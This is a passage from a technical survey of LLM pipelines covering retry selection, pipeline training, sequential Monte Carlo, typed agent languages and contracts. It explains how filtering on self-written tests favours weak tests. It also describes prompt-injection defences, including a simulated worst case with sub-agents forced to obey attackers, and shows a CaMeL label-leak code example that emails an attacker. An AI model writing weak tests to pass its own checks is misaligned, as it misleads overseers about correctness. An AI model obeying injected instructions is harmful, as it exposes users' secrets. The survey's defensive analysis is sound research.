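The result depends on which calls the scaffold repeats. If it starts again from call 1 after every failure, the share is 0.61. If it keeps the tests and repeats only call 2 until the code passes, every set of tests eventually gets passing code, so the share stays at 0.50. With a limit of three attempts at the code, the share is about 0.52. Both loops can be described in English as "retry until the tests pass", but they define different distributions.

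Selection can improve the code even as it weakens the tests. In the small causal model of the previous section, 60% of the code was robust. If only robust code solves the task, 60% of all runs solve it, compared with 77% of passing runs. Among passing runs, 63% of those with weak tests solve the task, as do all of those with thorough tests. A developer who tracked only the quality of the surviving code would see an improvement and could miss the change in the tests.

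The effect grows if the developer trains on the surviving runs and repeats the process. If each round of training reproduces the distribution of the runs it keeps, and the pass rates stay the same, each round multiplies the odds of weak tests by $0.95/0.6 \approx 1.58$. The share of weak tests reaches 91% after five rounds and 99% after ten.

In the causal diagram, rewarding call 1 only for valid tests removes its incentive to write weak ones. But training again favours weak tests if the developer then discards runs whose code failed and trains both calls on the rest. A correct diagram would have to include that filter as part of the reward.

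### Training a whole pipeline

*Type-Compliant Adaptation Cascades* (Lin, Peng and colleagues, 2025) trains all the calls in a pipeline together as one probabilistic program. A type-compliant adaptation cascade (TAC) is a graph whose nodes hold values of declared types, such as a list of strings or an arithmetic expression, and whose edges are either model calls or deterministic functions. Each model call has an *adaptor*, a small set of extra weights that training can change while the base model stays fixed.

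Two functions connect the model's text to the typed values. `parse` turns a string into an object of the required type or reports an error. `canon` turns an object back into one standard string, so that `parse(canon(o))` returns `o`. Without a standard form, the same list written with different spacing would count as several outcomes.

A call gives zero probability to any output $y$ that does not parse:

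$$\tilde{p}(y \mid x) = p_{LM}(y \mid x) \cdot \mathbb{1}[y \text{ is valid}].$$

A run's score is the product of these terms over all its calls. The scores of all possible runs add up to $\mathcal{Z}$, the probability that every node is valid. If call 1 of the running example returned a well-formed list of tests 90% of the time, and call 2 then returned a well-formed function 80% of the time, $\mathcal{Z}$ would be 0.72.

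Training aims to maximise the proper log-probability of good runs, $\log p = \log \tilde{p} - \log \mathcal{Z}$. Its gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights, includes the term $\nabla \log \mathcal{Z}$, which takes a lot of computation to estimate. Lin and colleagues drop this term and maximise $\log \tilde{p}$ instead. Since $\log \tilde{p} = \log p + \log \mathcal{Z}$, this favours valid outputs as well as a good fit.

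They prove two results about this shortcut. First, suppose a single setting of the weights maximises the proper objective and produces only valid outputs. That setting is then also the only maximum of the simpler objective, because $\tilde{p}$ can never exceed $p$ and the two are equal there. Second, no component of the dropped term can be larger than

$$2G(1 - \mathcal{Z}),$$

where $G$ is a limit on the gradient of any run's log-probability. The dropped term is the average gradient over valid runs minus the average over all runs, which is zero. Discarding invalid runs takes a probability of $1 - \mathcal{Z}$ away from them and spreads it over the valid ones, a total change of $2(1 - \mathcal{Z})$. In the example with $\mathcal{Z} = 0.72$ the bound is $0.56G$, which is too large to ignore. At $\mathcal{Z} = 0.995$ it is $0.01G$.

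The training loop generalises an earlier method, the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR):

1. Run the pipeline on a training question, resampling any call whose output doesn't parse, up to a limit.
2. Keep the run if its final answer matches the known answer.
3. If it fails, run a copy of the pipeline that uses the untrained model and sees the known answer as well as the question. Keep this run if it ends in that answer.
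4. Adjust the adaptors to make the kept runs more probable, and begin the next pass through the data.

Lin and colleagues note that the last step resembles REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward for each correct run. So the selection effect in the running example and the incentive in its causal diagram can describe the same training process. The TAC loop is safer than the test-then-code filter in one respect, because its answer key comes from outside the pipeline. The loop can still reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and step 3 makes that easier by revealing the answer in advance.

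The models learned the required formats quickly. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 7B on MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics questions, 83% of outputs failed to parse in the first pass and 1% in the second. By the ninth pass, the researchers estimated $\mathcal{Z}$ at 99.5%, so the dropped term mattered little.

They compared TACs with DSPy, a framework that improves a pipeline by searching for better prompts and examples. MGSM-SymPy requires the answer as an arithmetic expression, FinQA asks about financial reports, and MuSR tests reasoning over long stories. The table gives the accuracy of the best version of each method.

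| Task | Model | DSPy | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | Gemma 7B | 1.6% | 27.3% |
| MGSM | Gemma 2 27B | 81.9% | 82.2% |
| MGSM-SymPy | Gemma 2 27B | 57.1% | 75.9% |
| FinQA | Gemma 7B | 0.7% | 9.7% |
| FinQA | Gemma 2 27B | 12.7% | 34.0% |
| FinQA | Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 24.7% |
| MuSR | Gemma 7B | 36.5% | 62.6% |
| MuSR | Gemma 2 27B | 51.5% | 65.0% |
| MuSR | Qwen 3 8B | 61.5% | 63.7% |

TACs score highest in every row, but two rows are close, and TACs differ from DSPy in several ways at once. TACs train weights, while DSPy changes only prompts. On tasks where the model writes its answer freely, a TAC also pools 32 sampled runs. On MGSM-SymPy, the TAC scored 69.5% before any training, so most of its lead over DSPy there did not come from training. On FinQA, DSPy ran without examples in its prompts because they would not fit.

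The MuSR results show a benefit of having probabilities. With Gemma 2 27B, the TAC scored 51.6% when the model generated answers freely, about the same as DSPy. The TAC scored 65.0% when Lin and colleagues used the model's probabilities to score each possible answer and chose the one with the highest score.

Requiring valid output does not correct the bias towards weak tests, because weak and thorough tests are both valid lists of tests. However, `parse` can run any check, including one by another model, so a developer could define a type that only thorough tests satisfy. Errors in that check would then affect the pipeline.

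### Steering runs before they finish

Importance sampling wastes computation on runs that go wrong early. *Sequential Monte Carlo* (SMC) reallocates that computation during the run. It starts $N$ copies of the program, called *particles*, and runs each to the next scoring point. It then draws $N$ new particles from the current set with probability proportional to their weights, so low-weight particles tend to disappear and high-weight ones tend to be copied. Finally, it resets the weights to equal values and continues running the particles.

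In another demonstration on the hexagonal numbers, Mandel and colleagues placed a scoring point between a call that writes a plan and a call that writes the code. Two of the five plans scored well. Resampling left three copies of one and two of the other, and all five particles then produced correct code.

The test-then-code pipeline could have a scoring point between its two calls. If a factor there doubles the weight of thorough tests, the share of weak tests among passing runs falls from 61% to 44%. A factor of 1.58 would restore an even split between weak and thorough tests. Choosing that number requires measured pass rates, as does the corrected reward in the causal diagram.

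The best evidence that resampling helps in multi-call pipelines comes from an agent that proves theorems in Rocq, a proof assistant. The agent writes a proof, runs the checker and tries to repair any errors, and the number of errors determines the particle's weight. Mandel and colleagues gave the agent 244 problems, with a fixed token budget for each. With one particle, it solved 73 on average. With forty particles, it solved 88 without resampling and 95 with it.

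SMC can also work inside a single call, token by token. In *Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o writes a steering program for each task, and a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, carries it out. For example, if the task is to write a sentence with a given word in a given position, the program forces the word into place and multiplies the particle's weight by the probability that the small model gives it there. Particles in which the word fits badly usually drop out.

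On sentence tasks like this, the small model alone met the constraints 4% of the time and GPT-4o alone 24%. The steered small model met them 81% of the time with SMC and 87% with importance sampling. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 met them 95% of the time. The steered sentences were less coherent, scoring 5.7 out of 10 with SMC and 5.3 with importance sampling, compared with 9.0 for the small model alone.

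How many particles does SMC need? Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, take as the target the model's own distribution reweighted by the final reward. A perfect score for a partial run would be its expected final reward. For a run of $H$ steps and $N$ particles, they prove that the distance between SMC's output distribution and the target is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{H^2\, C_{\text{act}}\,(C_{\chi^2} + 1)}{N}}.$$

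Here $C_{\text{act}}$ limits how much a single step can multiply the expected reward, and $C_{\chi^2}$ measures the effect of errors in the scores. Keeping the same guarantee for a run twice as long takes four times as many particles. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that SMC reduces computation from exponential to polynomial in the run length $T$ if the inconsistency between scores at successive steps shrinks in proportion to $1/T$.

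These theorems concern faithful sampling, which is different from answering correctly. Golowich and colleagues found that SMC beat best-of-n on most problems in the Math500 benchmark. But on the ten problems they examined more closely, scores further from the theoretical ideal often gave higher accuracy. They suspect that exaggerated scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively, though they also remove some correct ones. Losing some correct partial solutions is acceptable to a user who wants only one right answer.

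### Probable and correct

A pipeline can return an answer with probability 0.9 without that answer having a 90% chance of being right. *Assigning semantic meaning to probabilistic programs* (Nicolini, 2026) treats this difference as the central problem for scaffolds. It proposes a framework, Probabilistic Language Programming, that distinguishes the trace of a run, its output string, and what the output means for the task. The program defines a distribution over traces, but whether an answer is correct also depends on a mapping from outputs to their meaning for the task, which the model's probabilities don't supply.

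The first demonstration on the hexagonal numbers shows how much a formula's final weight can differ from its share of runs. The wrong formula appeared in 60% of runs but had a final weight of 0.00005, while the correct one appeared in 20% and had a weight of 0.99988. The weighting worked because the scores happened to favour the correct formula. If they had favoured the wrong one, the program could have given it the higher weight instead.

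Nicolini therefore treats a judge as a measuring instrument with two error rates. Its quality is the rate at which it accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. In the running example, if only robust code solves the task, both thorough and weak tests accept all correct code. Thorough tests accept none of the wrong code and weak tests accept 87.5% of it, so their qualities are 1 and 0.125. The condition "the tests pass" is written the same way in both cases, but it is much stronger evidence that the code is correct when the tests are thorough.

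More samples help less than their number suggests if they share a mistake. Nicolini's approximation for $K$ samples whose correctness has correlation $\rho$ is an effective number of

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K - 1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, 32 samples are equivalent to about two independent ones. Reweighting also can't recover a correct answer that the model almost never produces. In that case, Nicolini recommends changing what the model generates, such as through better context or a different decomposition, before improving the judge.

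The weights may not be probabilities of anything. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2026) points out that some probabilistic programs don't correspond to any joint distribution over data and results. A `factor` accepts any number, so a developer can count the same evidence twice. If a judge gives two runs scores of 0.9 and 0.6, their normalised weights are 0.60 and 0.40. Applying the same scores again changes the weights to 0.69 and 0.31 without any new evidence. Mandel and colleagues accept that factors are often imperfect and plan to calibrate them.

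Experiments confirm that weighting can reduce accuracy. On MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, importance sampling with five particles raised the accuracy of IBM's granite4-small from 69.7% to 80.5%. On the harder LiveCodeBench, the same method lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 20.8% to 8.0%, even though at least one of five runs was correct on 40.2% of the problems. Bad scores may not be the only cause, because majority voting, which ignores the scores, also lowered accuracy, to 12.5%.

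Grand and colleagues found a clearer case in which favoring likely text reduced correctness. On a task that required sentences containing particular words, the success rate fell as they increased the number of particles beyond eight. The model assigned low probability to the required words, so resampling after each word removed the particles that contained them.

Tying the weights to something outside the model addresses this objection. The theorem-proving agent does this, since a problem counts as solved only if the Rocq checker accepts the proof. Most tasks have no such checker, and for them a precise posterior distribution describes the judge's preferences.

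### Models that return only text

A company that hosts a model may return its replies without their probabilities. This is a smaller obstacle than it seems. When the pipeline draws its replies from the same model that defines the target distribution, the importance weight is

$$\frac{p(\text{run}) \times \text{score}}{p(\text{run})} = \text{score},$$

so the model's probabilities cancel. Rejection sampling, voting, and SMC between calls need only samples and a score.

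Other methods need more access to the model. PPDL's judge compares the probabilities of the words "true" and "false". If those probabilities weren't available, a developer could run the judge many times and count its verdicts, though the extra calls would cost more. Grand and colleagues' programs can draw text under one prompt and score it under another, in which case the probabilities no longer cancel. GPT-4o, which wrote the programs, only had to return text, but the small model that followed them had to return probabilities. Training a TAC also requires gradients, which means having access to the model's weights.

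When a model reasons before answering, the token probabilities it reports give $p(A \mid Q, H)$ only for the reasoning $H$ it sampled. Estimating $p(A \mid Q)$ still requires averaging over many samples of $H$.

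## Typed programs as descriptions of how calls compose

A typed program describes a pipeline as functions that pass values to one another. Each function declares a *type*, a checkable description of a value's form, such as "a list of test cases", for its input and its output. A type checker can examine the whole program before anyone runs it, and the errors it rules out can't occur whatever the model replies. Types contain no probabilities, so they can't be used to predict how often a pipeline succeeds.

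The best argument for types is that most failures that can be ruled out in advance are in the scaffold. A developer can ensure that the code never treats a sentence as a number, even though nobody can prove that a model's next answer will be right. In an example from *Play by the Type Rules* (2025), a database query asks a model for a number and compares the reply with a basketball player's age. The model replies "The answer is 40." The database program SQLite ranks any text above any number, so the comparison is true whatever the player's age, and no error appears. Checking that the reply is an integer would catch the mistake before the comparison.

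Similarly, if the test-then-code pipeline represents both tests and code as plain strings, a developer can write `run(T, C)` instead of `run(C, T)` and get no warning. Giving tests and code different types makes the type checker reject the swapped call.

Such checks add little time. Liu's checker for agent configurations takes about five microseconds per file, while a typical model call takes one to three seconds. It is less clear how many real bugs types would prevent. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026), a study of bug reports from five agent frameworks, finds API-related causes behind several kinds of symptom. A type checker catches some API mistakes, such as a missing argument, but not others, such as a changed default value. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026), a study of 409 fixed bugs, notes that framework defects can cause anything from crashes to silent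 errors in meaning. Types are most useful against silent errors, since developers notice crashes anyway.

### From prompt languages to enforced schemas

Developers added types to model calls well before anyone wrote a formal theory of agents. LMQL, a query language from ETH Zurich that appeared in December 2022, lets a developer leave gaps in a prompt and constrain what may fill each one, such as a choice from a fixed list. While the model generates text, LMQL blocks tokens that would violate these constraints.

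In DSPy, released in 2023, a *signature* such as `question -> answer` names the inputs and outputs of a call, and the framework writes the prompt. *Assertions*, added in December 2023, set conditions on the output. If a reply broke one, the pipeline tried again with the failed reply and an error message in the prompt. DSPy has since replaced assertions with modules that retry until an output scores high enough on a scoring function, so this part of the typed approach is now closer to the scored runs of probabilistic programming.

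Schema-constrained output is the most widely adopted approach. OpenAI added it to its API in August 2024, and Google and Anthropic offer it too. The developer supplies a schema, such as "an object with a name and a list of integers", and the server allows only tokens that fit it. This guarantees the form of a complete reply but does not ensure that the integers are right.

*Imprompt* (2026), a more recent prompt language, has a deliberately permissive formal type system. A *cast* makes the checker treat an expression as having a different type. Most languages allow this only between compatible types, but Imprompt allows a cast from any well-typed expression to any type, so the type after a cast records what the developer wants the value to be. Type checking always terminates, and it can still reject a program that uses a value inconsistently with its declared type.

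### The grammar of $\lambda_A$

*A typed language for agent coordination* (2026) argues that agent frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI are largely ad hoc and don't use what mathematicians and computer scientists know about typed composition. Liu's $\lambda_A$ is a detailed attempt to apply that knowledge. It is a *lambda calculus*, a minimal language built from functions and their application, with extra expressions for the parts of an agent. The basic type is $\mathbf{Str}$, the type of strings, and $\tau_1 \to \tau_2$ is the type of functions from $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$.

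| Expression | Meaning | Type |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{lam}\ p\ \theta$ | Call a model with system prompt $p$ and settings $\theta$ | $\mathbf{Str} \to \mathbf{Str}$ |
| $\mathbf{tool}[f]$ | Run the external function $f$ | The type of $f$ |
| $e_1 \gg e_2$ | Run $e_1$ and give its result to $e_2$ | From the input type of $e_1$ to the output type of $e_2$, if $e_2$ accepts what $e_1$ returns |
| $\mathbf{if}\ e_1\ \mathbf{then}\ e_2\ \mathbf{else}\ e_3$ | Choose between two expressions | $\tau$, if both have type $\tau$ |
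| $\mathbf{case}\ e\ \mathbf{of}\ \{l_i \Rightarrow e_i\}$ | Use $e$ to pick a label, then run that label's branch | $\tau \to \tau'$, if every branch has that type |
| $\langle e_1, e_2 \rangle$, $\pi_1 e$, $\pi_2 e$ | Make a pair, or take one half of it | $\tau_1 \times \tau_2$ for the pair |
| $\mathbf{guard}\ e\ P$ | Run $e$ and fail unless its result satisfies $P$ | $\tau \to \{x : \tau' \mid P(x)\}$ |
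| $\mathbf{fix}_n\ e$ | Loop, with the limit $n$ | $\tau \to \tau$, if $e : (\tau \to \tau) \to (\tau \to \tau)$ |
| $\mathbf{mem}\ e\ \sigma$ | Run $e$ with a persistent store $\sigma$ | The type of $e$ |
| $e_1 \oplus_p e_2$ | Choose $e_1$ with probability $p$, otherwise $e_2$ | $\tau$, if both have type $\tau$ |

The type in the guard row is a *refinement type*, which contains only the values that satisfy $P$. $P$ has to be *decidable*, meaning that a program can always determine whether a value satisfies it.

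Liu argues that agent configuration files already describe such terms. One example is a coding agent that uses the model qwen3-max, stops after at most 20 steps, and stores its memory in a database. It has two remote tools, `sum` and `improve`, and a local tool called `terminate`. Slightly simplified, it becomes this term:

```
mem (fix_20 (λs. case (lam p θ >> tool[parse]) of
                   sum       => tool[sum] >> s
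                   improve   => tool[improve] >> s
                   terminate => tool[id]
            )) σ
```

The variable `s` stands for the same loop with one fewer round left. In each round the model takes the current state as input, and `parse` turns its reply into a label. The result of `sum` or `improve` goes back into the loop. The `terminate` branch returns its input unchanged, which ends the loop. Every branch has type $\mathbf{Str} \to \mathbf{Str}$, so the whole agent does too.

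Liu's abbreviated version omits `parse` and passes the model's reply directly to `case`. The typing rules don't allow this, because a reply is a string and `case` needs a label.

Writing the agent as a term makes some mistakes visible. Without the `terminate` tool, every branch would call `s`, and the agent could stop only by running out of rounds. Liu built a checker for 26 such patterns and ran it on 835 configurations from GitHub.

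### What type safety guarantees

The main theorem, type safety, states that evaluating a term of type $\tau$ either produces a value of type $\tau$ or stops at a failed guard. The proof repeatedly applies two properties. *Progress* means that a well-typed term that isn't a value can take another step unless a guard has failed. *Preservation* means that each step leaves the type unchanged.

The theorem assumes that every tool returns a result for every input. In the term above, `parse` is a tool, so the theorem assumes it returns a result even when a reply names no known tool, which is the most common way for an agent to go wrong at this point. A real parser needs an extra label for such replies, and `case` needs a branch to handle it. The type checker can then confirm that the branch exists.

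Liu checked much of the theory in Coq, a proof assistant, with 43 completed proofs and five unfinished ones. The proof of type safety is complete, but it relies on preservation, whose proof has a gap in its treatment of `case`. Coq lets a finished proof assume a result whose own proof is unfinished. The gap may be easy to fill, but `case` is the expression that selects an agent's next action.

For a pipeline of plain model calls, the type safety theorem guarantees only that a string comes out. Every call has type $\mathbf{Str} \to \mathbf{Str}$, so the calls type-check in any order, including orders that make no sense. More informative types require guards or parsers, which the developer has to write.

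### A limit of 20 that allows a million rounds

Two of Liu's theorems concern the loop. One is the termination result, that $\mathbf{fix}_n\ e$ stops within $n$ rounds. The other limits the loop's cost. If $c_i$ is the cost of using model or tool $i$, then

$$\text{cost} \le n \times \max_i c_i.$$

A developer could use this to set a budget before deployment. In Liu's example, an agent limited to 20 steps at one cent per call can spend at most 20 cents.

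The proof is by induction. A loop with limit $n$ runs one round, then continues as a loop with limit $n-1$, which takes at most $n-1$ rounds, for a total of at most $n$. This requires the body to call `s` at most once per round, which is asserted in the proof, but the typing rules don't enforce it.

Consider the body $\lambda s.\,\lambda x.\,s\,(s\,x)$, which calls the loop twice. If $s$ has type $\mathbf{Str} \to \mathbf{Str}$ and $x$ has type $\mathbf{Str}$, then $s\,x$ is a string, and so is $s\,(s\,x)$. The body therefore has type $(\mathbf{Str} \to \mathbf{Str}) \to (\mathbf{Str} \to \mathbf{Str})$, exactly as the rule for $\mathbf{fix}_n$ requires. Each round now starts two loops with limit $n-1$, so the number of rounds is

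$$U(0) = 0, \qquad U(n) = 1 + 2\,U(n-1) = 2^n - 1.$$

With a limit of 20, that makes 1,048,575 rounds. If each round includes a one-cent model call, the calls cost \$10,485.75 instead of the expected 20 cents.

The loop still stops, because its recursive calls can nest at most $n$ deep. But the theorem's count is wrong, and the cost bound depends on that count. Liu lists termination among the results proved in Coq, but not the cost bound. Since the printed theorem is false under the printed rules, the Coq version must either state something weaker, such as that the loop eventually stops, or include an assumption that the printed rules lack.

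The coding agent above avoids this problem because, although it mentions `s` in two branches, only one branch runs in each round. The printed cost bound is still too low for this agent, because the proof counts one model call or tool use per round and the agent makes one of each. When testing the bound, Liu allowed two per round, so an agent limited to 20 rounds could make 40 calls or tool uses, and it made 15. The same paper therefore gives a maximum of 20 cents in one place and 40 cents in another.

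A corrected bound needs two more numbers. If each round makes at most $m$ model calls and tool uses, and calls the loop at most $b$ times, then

$$\text{cost} \le m \times \max_i c_i \times (1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^{n-1}).$$

With $b = 1$ this is $m \times n \times \max_i c_i$. It also needs a limit on prompt length, because each successive call costs more when an agent adds every tool result to its state.

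Factored cognition usually has $b > 1$. Ought's recursive recipe calls itself once for every sub-question. At depth 2, with five sub-questions each time, its `solve` function runs 31 times, and the runs nest three deep. The recipe makes 37 model calls in total, whereas a bound of three rounds with two calls each would permit six.

Runaway costs are a practical problem. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, describe agents that keep repeating model calls, tool uses or handoffs because nothing effectively limits the loop. They trace these failures to the interaction between an agent's logic, its framework and its stopping rules, so a developer who reads only one of the three could easily miss the problem.

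A stricter type system could repair the bound. A program can use a value of *affine* type at most once. If `s` had an affine type, the checker would reject $s\,(s\,x)$ but accept the coding agent, since its two uses are in alternative branches. It would also reject Ought's recipe, even though that recipe calls itself several times for good reason.

Making the budget affine is more promising. *Token Budgets* (2026) does this in Rust, so that no part of a program can spend the same budget twice. The rule is "at most once" rather than "exactly once" so that an agent that finishes early can leave money unspent. A branching recipe would then have to divide its budget among its sub-questions, and the total would stay within the limit however the recipe branched.

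### The restriction to temperature 0

Liu simplifies each call to a fixed function from text to text, which excludes many real agents, including the coding agent above, whose configuration sets the temperature to 0.7. Liu defends this by noting that 72% of the configurations that specify a temperature set it at 0.3 or lower, but replies are still random at a low temperature.

For type safety and termination, the restriction matters less than it seems, because the proofs require only that each call return some string. We can fix the replies for a run in advance, as Garby and colleagues do with their oracle, and apply the same reasoning to that run.

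The restriction to deterministic calls affects which pipelines count as equivalent. If a call always gives the same reply, calling the model five times and taking a vote is the same as calling it once, and retrying a failed call with the same prompt is pointless. Both techniques often help in practice because replies vary. Liu leaves to future work an extension in which a call returns a distribution over strings.

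### Weak tests have the right type

In a language with more informative types than $\mathbf{Str}$, the functions of the test-then-code pipeline could have these types:

```
write_tests : Task -> Tests
write_code  : Task × Tests -> Code
run         : Code × Tests -> Bool
```

A call that writes only weak tests type-checks, because weak tests are valid values of type `Tests`. A pipeline also type-checks if its code always fails, since "true" and "false" have the same type. The values of the pass rates, 0.95 and 0.6, don't affect the result of type checking.

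Besides checking that the list is valid, a guard could run the tests against a program known to be wrong and reject any tests that the program passes. Under the assumptions of the running example, 87.5% of wrong programs pass weak tests and none pass thorough ones, so a guard that uses one randomly chosen wrong program would reject 87.5% of weak tests and keep every thorough one. If call 1 produces weak and thorough tests equally often and runs again after each rejection, the share of weak tests falls from 50% to 11%.

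This works only if someone can supply wrong programs for each task. The guard also runs after the call to check whether the tests are good enough, so the type checker can confirm only that the guard is in place.

### Types that record where data came from

Ordinary types describe a value's form, but as *LACUNA* (2026) points out, they don't determine which data an agent's code may use or what effects it may have. *Information-flow control* adds such restrictions by attaching a label to each value, such as "untrusted" for text from the web or "secret" for a bank balance. A value computed from several others receives all of their labels, and the program blocks any attempt to send a value somewhere its labels don't allow. The main purpose is to defend against *prompt injection*, in which a model reads a web page or an email and follows an instruction hidden there.

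*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) shows that ordinary Haskell types can do part of this job. A Haskell function's type also shows which effects the function may have, such as writing to a file. In the paper's system, ELBA, the model acts by writing a short Haskell program. ELBA type-checks the program, sends any error back to the model for another attempt, and runs only programs that pass.

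One of their agents compiles a bibliography that may contain only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The agent can get a value of type `Trusted Bib` only from the function that fetches a DBLP entry, and the function that adds entries to the file accepts only that type. A separate effect type, `BibIO`, stops the agent from writing to the file in any other way.

If Haskell enforces a property for every well-typed program, and both the scaffold and the agent's programs must type-check, then the whole system has that property whatever the model writes. Here the property is that every entry came from DBLP, though the entries could still be irrelevant to the user's question.

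The same technique can prevent the test-then-code pipeline from using model-written tests to check model-written code, which ordinary types don't do. If `run` accepts only `Trusted Tests`, and the only function that returns this type loads tests written by people, the pipeline no longer type-checks because its tests come from a model. The type checker still can't distinguish weak tests from thorough ones.

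For more complex policies, whose labels must change during a run, ELBA uses an existing Haskell library that checks the labels at run time. Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Current models resisted all the standard attacks without any policy, so the researchers simulated a worst case by forcing sub-agents to follow the attacker's instructions. Each of the four models then resisted all 735 attacks with the policy on, compared with 425 to 621 with it off. The policy also blocked legitimate work, and the number of tasks completed under attack fell by 33% to 44%, depending on the model.

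Run-time labels are easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues found a leak of this kind in CaMeL, an earlier defence against prompt injection:

```
a = True
b = True
if balance > limit: a = False
if a: b = False
if b: send_email("attacker", "rich")
```

Suppose the balance is secret and above the limit. The third line sets `a` to false and labels it secret. The program then skips the assignment to `b`, so `b` stays true and unlabeled, and the email goes out. If the balance is below the limit, `b` becomes false and no email goes out. Either way, the attacker learns whether the balance is above the limit. A checker that analyzes the code before it runs can detect that `b` depends on `a`, which depends on the balance.

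Run-time checks are an alternative to static types. The LLMbda calculus has no types and attaches its labels at run time, yet Garby and colleagues prove *noninterference* for every program in it, including agents that write and run their own code. Noninterference means that changing the secret inputs cannot change the distribution of public results, except through whether the program finishes. Unlike a static check, which finds a violation before the first call, a run-time check finds it only when a run reaches it.

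Labels become less precise at every model call. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), nobody yet knows how to track which parts of a prompt influenced a reply, so the only safe assumption is that the reply carries every label in the prompt, and one untrusted web page makes the whole reply untrusted. ELBA can limit the spread of labels by running a sub-agent separately and returning its reply as a sealed value, which the main agent can pass to a tool without reading. In factored cognition, however, the final call must read the sub-answers to combine them, so its answer carries all of their labels.

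## Contracts as assumptions about each call

A type can guarantee that call 1 of the test-then-code pipeline returns a list of tests. A *contract* can also require the tests to be good enough to catch wrong code. It consists of a *precondition*, which a step may assume, and a *postcondition*, which the step must ensure.

Although nobody can prove what a model will write, a developer can prove that a pipeline gives the right result if every call meets its contract. The scaffold can then check the contracts during each run. A failed check shows which call went wrong, which a wrong final answer usually doesn't. The proof still holds when the model is replaced, so the developer only has to find out whether the new model meets the same contracts.

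### Hoare triples

The notation comes from Hoare logic, which the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced in 1969 for proving programs correct. A *Hoare triple* $\{A\}\ s\ \{G\}$ means that if $A$ holds before step $s$ runs, $G$ holds afterwards. An example from *FM-Agent* (2026), which applies the logic to large software systems, is $\{x > 0\}\ y := x + 1\ \{y > 1\}$. Two triples combine if the first step delivers what the second assumes:

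$$\frac{\{A\}\ s_1\ \{B\} \qquad \{B\}\ s_2\ \{G\}}{\{A\}\ s_1; s_2\ \{G\}}$$

If both triples above the line hold, so does the one below it.

For the test-then-code pipeline, say that the tests $T$ *cover* the task $Q$ if every program that passes $T$ solves $Q$. The contracts could then be:

| Step | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Call 1 | $Q$ states a task | $T$ is a valid list of tests that covers $Q$ |
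| Call 2 | $T$ covers $Q$ | $C$ is a program, and $T$ still covers $Q$ |
| `run` | $C$ is a program, and $T$ covers $Q$ | If `passed` is true, $C$ solves $Q$ |

Together these prove that, if the test runner works, the code solves the task whenever `passed` is true. The contracts supply the assumption about the calls that the proof needs. Almost all of that assumption concerns call 1, since call 2 may return any program.

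Contracts also suit pipelines whose number of calls varies. Suppose each answering call in Ought's recursive recipe is correct whenever the notes in its prompt are correct. Then, by induction on depth, the whole recipe is correct however many sub-questions it generates. The assumption is hardest to meet at depth 0, where the call has no notes.

### A postcondition that excludes weak tests

The proof for the test-then-code pipeline is hard to use because it depends on tests that "cover" the task. Suppose $Q$ asks for a function on the whole numbers, and $T$ is a finite list of inputs with their correct outputs. Some program gives the right answers on those inputs and wrong answers everywhere else. It passes $T$ without solving $Q$, so no finite list of this kind covers the task.

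In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, which extends the same idea to systems of interacting components, such a contract is *inconsistent*. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, define a contract by an assumption $A$ about a component's environment and a guarantee $G$ about the component, each of them a set of behaviours. A component with behaviours $M$ meets the contract if

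$$M \subseteq G \cup \overline{A},$$

where $\overline{A}$ contains the behaviours that violate the assumption. A contract is inconsistent if the set on the right is empty, because then no component can meet it.

A usable postcondition has to be weaker. It could require the tests to reject a fixed list of wrong programs, like the guard described earlier. A program can check this, but the check doesn't cover wrong programs missing from the list. Or the postcondition could require the tests to reject any wrong program that call 2 would actually write, as thorough tests do in the running example. That would be enough for the proof, but it depends on the model's distribution, so nobody can check it by reading the tests. In both cases, someone must also decide what counts as solving a task stated in English.

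The definition does help assign blame. If call 1 writes weak tests and call 2 then writes wrong code that passes them, call 2 has met its contract, because its assumption was false. Xiao and colleagues' monitor gives different verdicts for failed assumptions and broken guarantees. In their example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that the agent keeps refunds within the authorised limit. Dantas and colleagues propose using such contracts as interfaces between agents, but found no general framework for verifying arbitrary arrangements of agents.

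### Lean4Agent's three layers

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies contracts to whole workflows. It represents a workflow as a graph of steps, most of them model calls with English instructions, and checks it with a library written in Lean.

Layer 1 checks the graph's structure, much as a compiler would. It catches steps that read a variable no earlier step provides. In one example, four branches run in parallel and the workflow never gathers their results.

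Layer 2 checks the contracts before the workflow runs. Each condition is a list of *predicates*, such as "this variable is a non-empty string" or "this variable matches a given JSON schema". The steps and their conditions form a *semantic workflow graph*. The checker starts with the facts about the inputs and follows the graph. At each step, it checks that the preconditions are among the facts established so far, then adds the step's postconditions to those facts. In one faulty workflow, the postconditions of the step that finds evidence specify a field called `snippets`, but the preconditions of the step that writes the answer require `passages` and `summary`.

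Some predicates concern information that no variable holds. For example, one bug-fixing workflow ran every step without the conversation history, so the step that checked the fix had no access to its details. Other predicates apply to the whole graph, such as a rule that a workflow must judge the options of a multiple-choice question independently.

Layer 3 searches a recorded run for the step that broke its contract. Lean evaluates predicates with exact definitions, other programs check things like test results, and a model judges those defined only in English. Across the 12 workflows in the main experiments, 1,302 of the 1,460 predicates needed no model.

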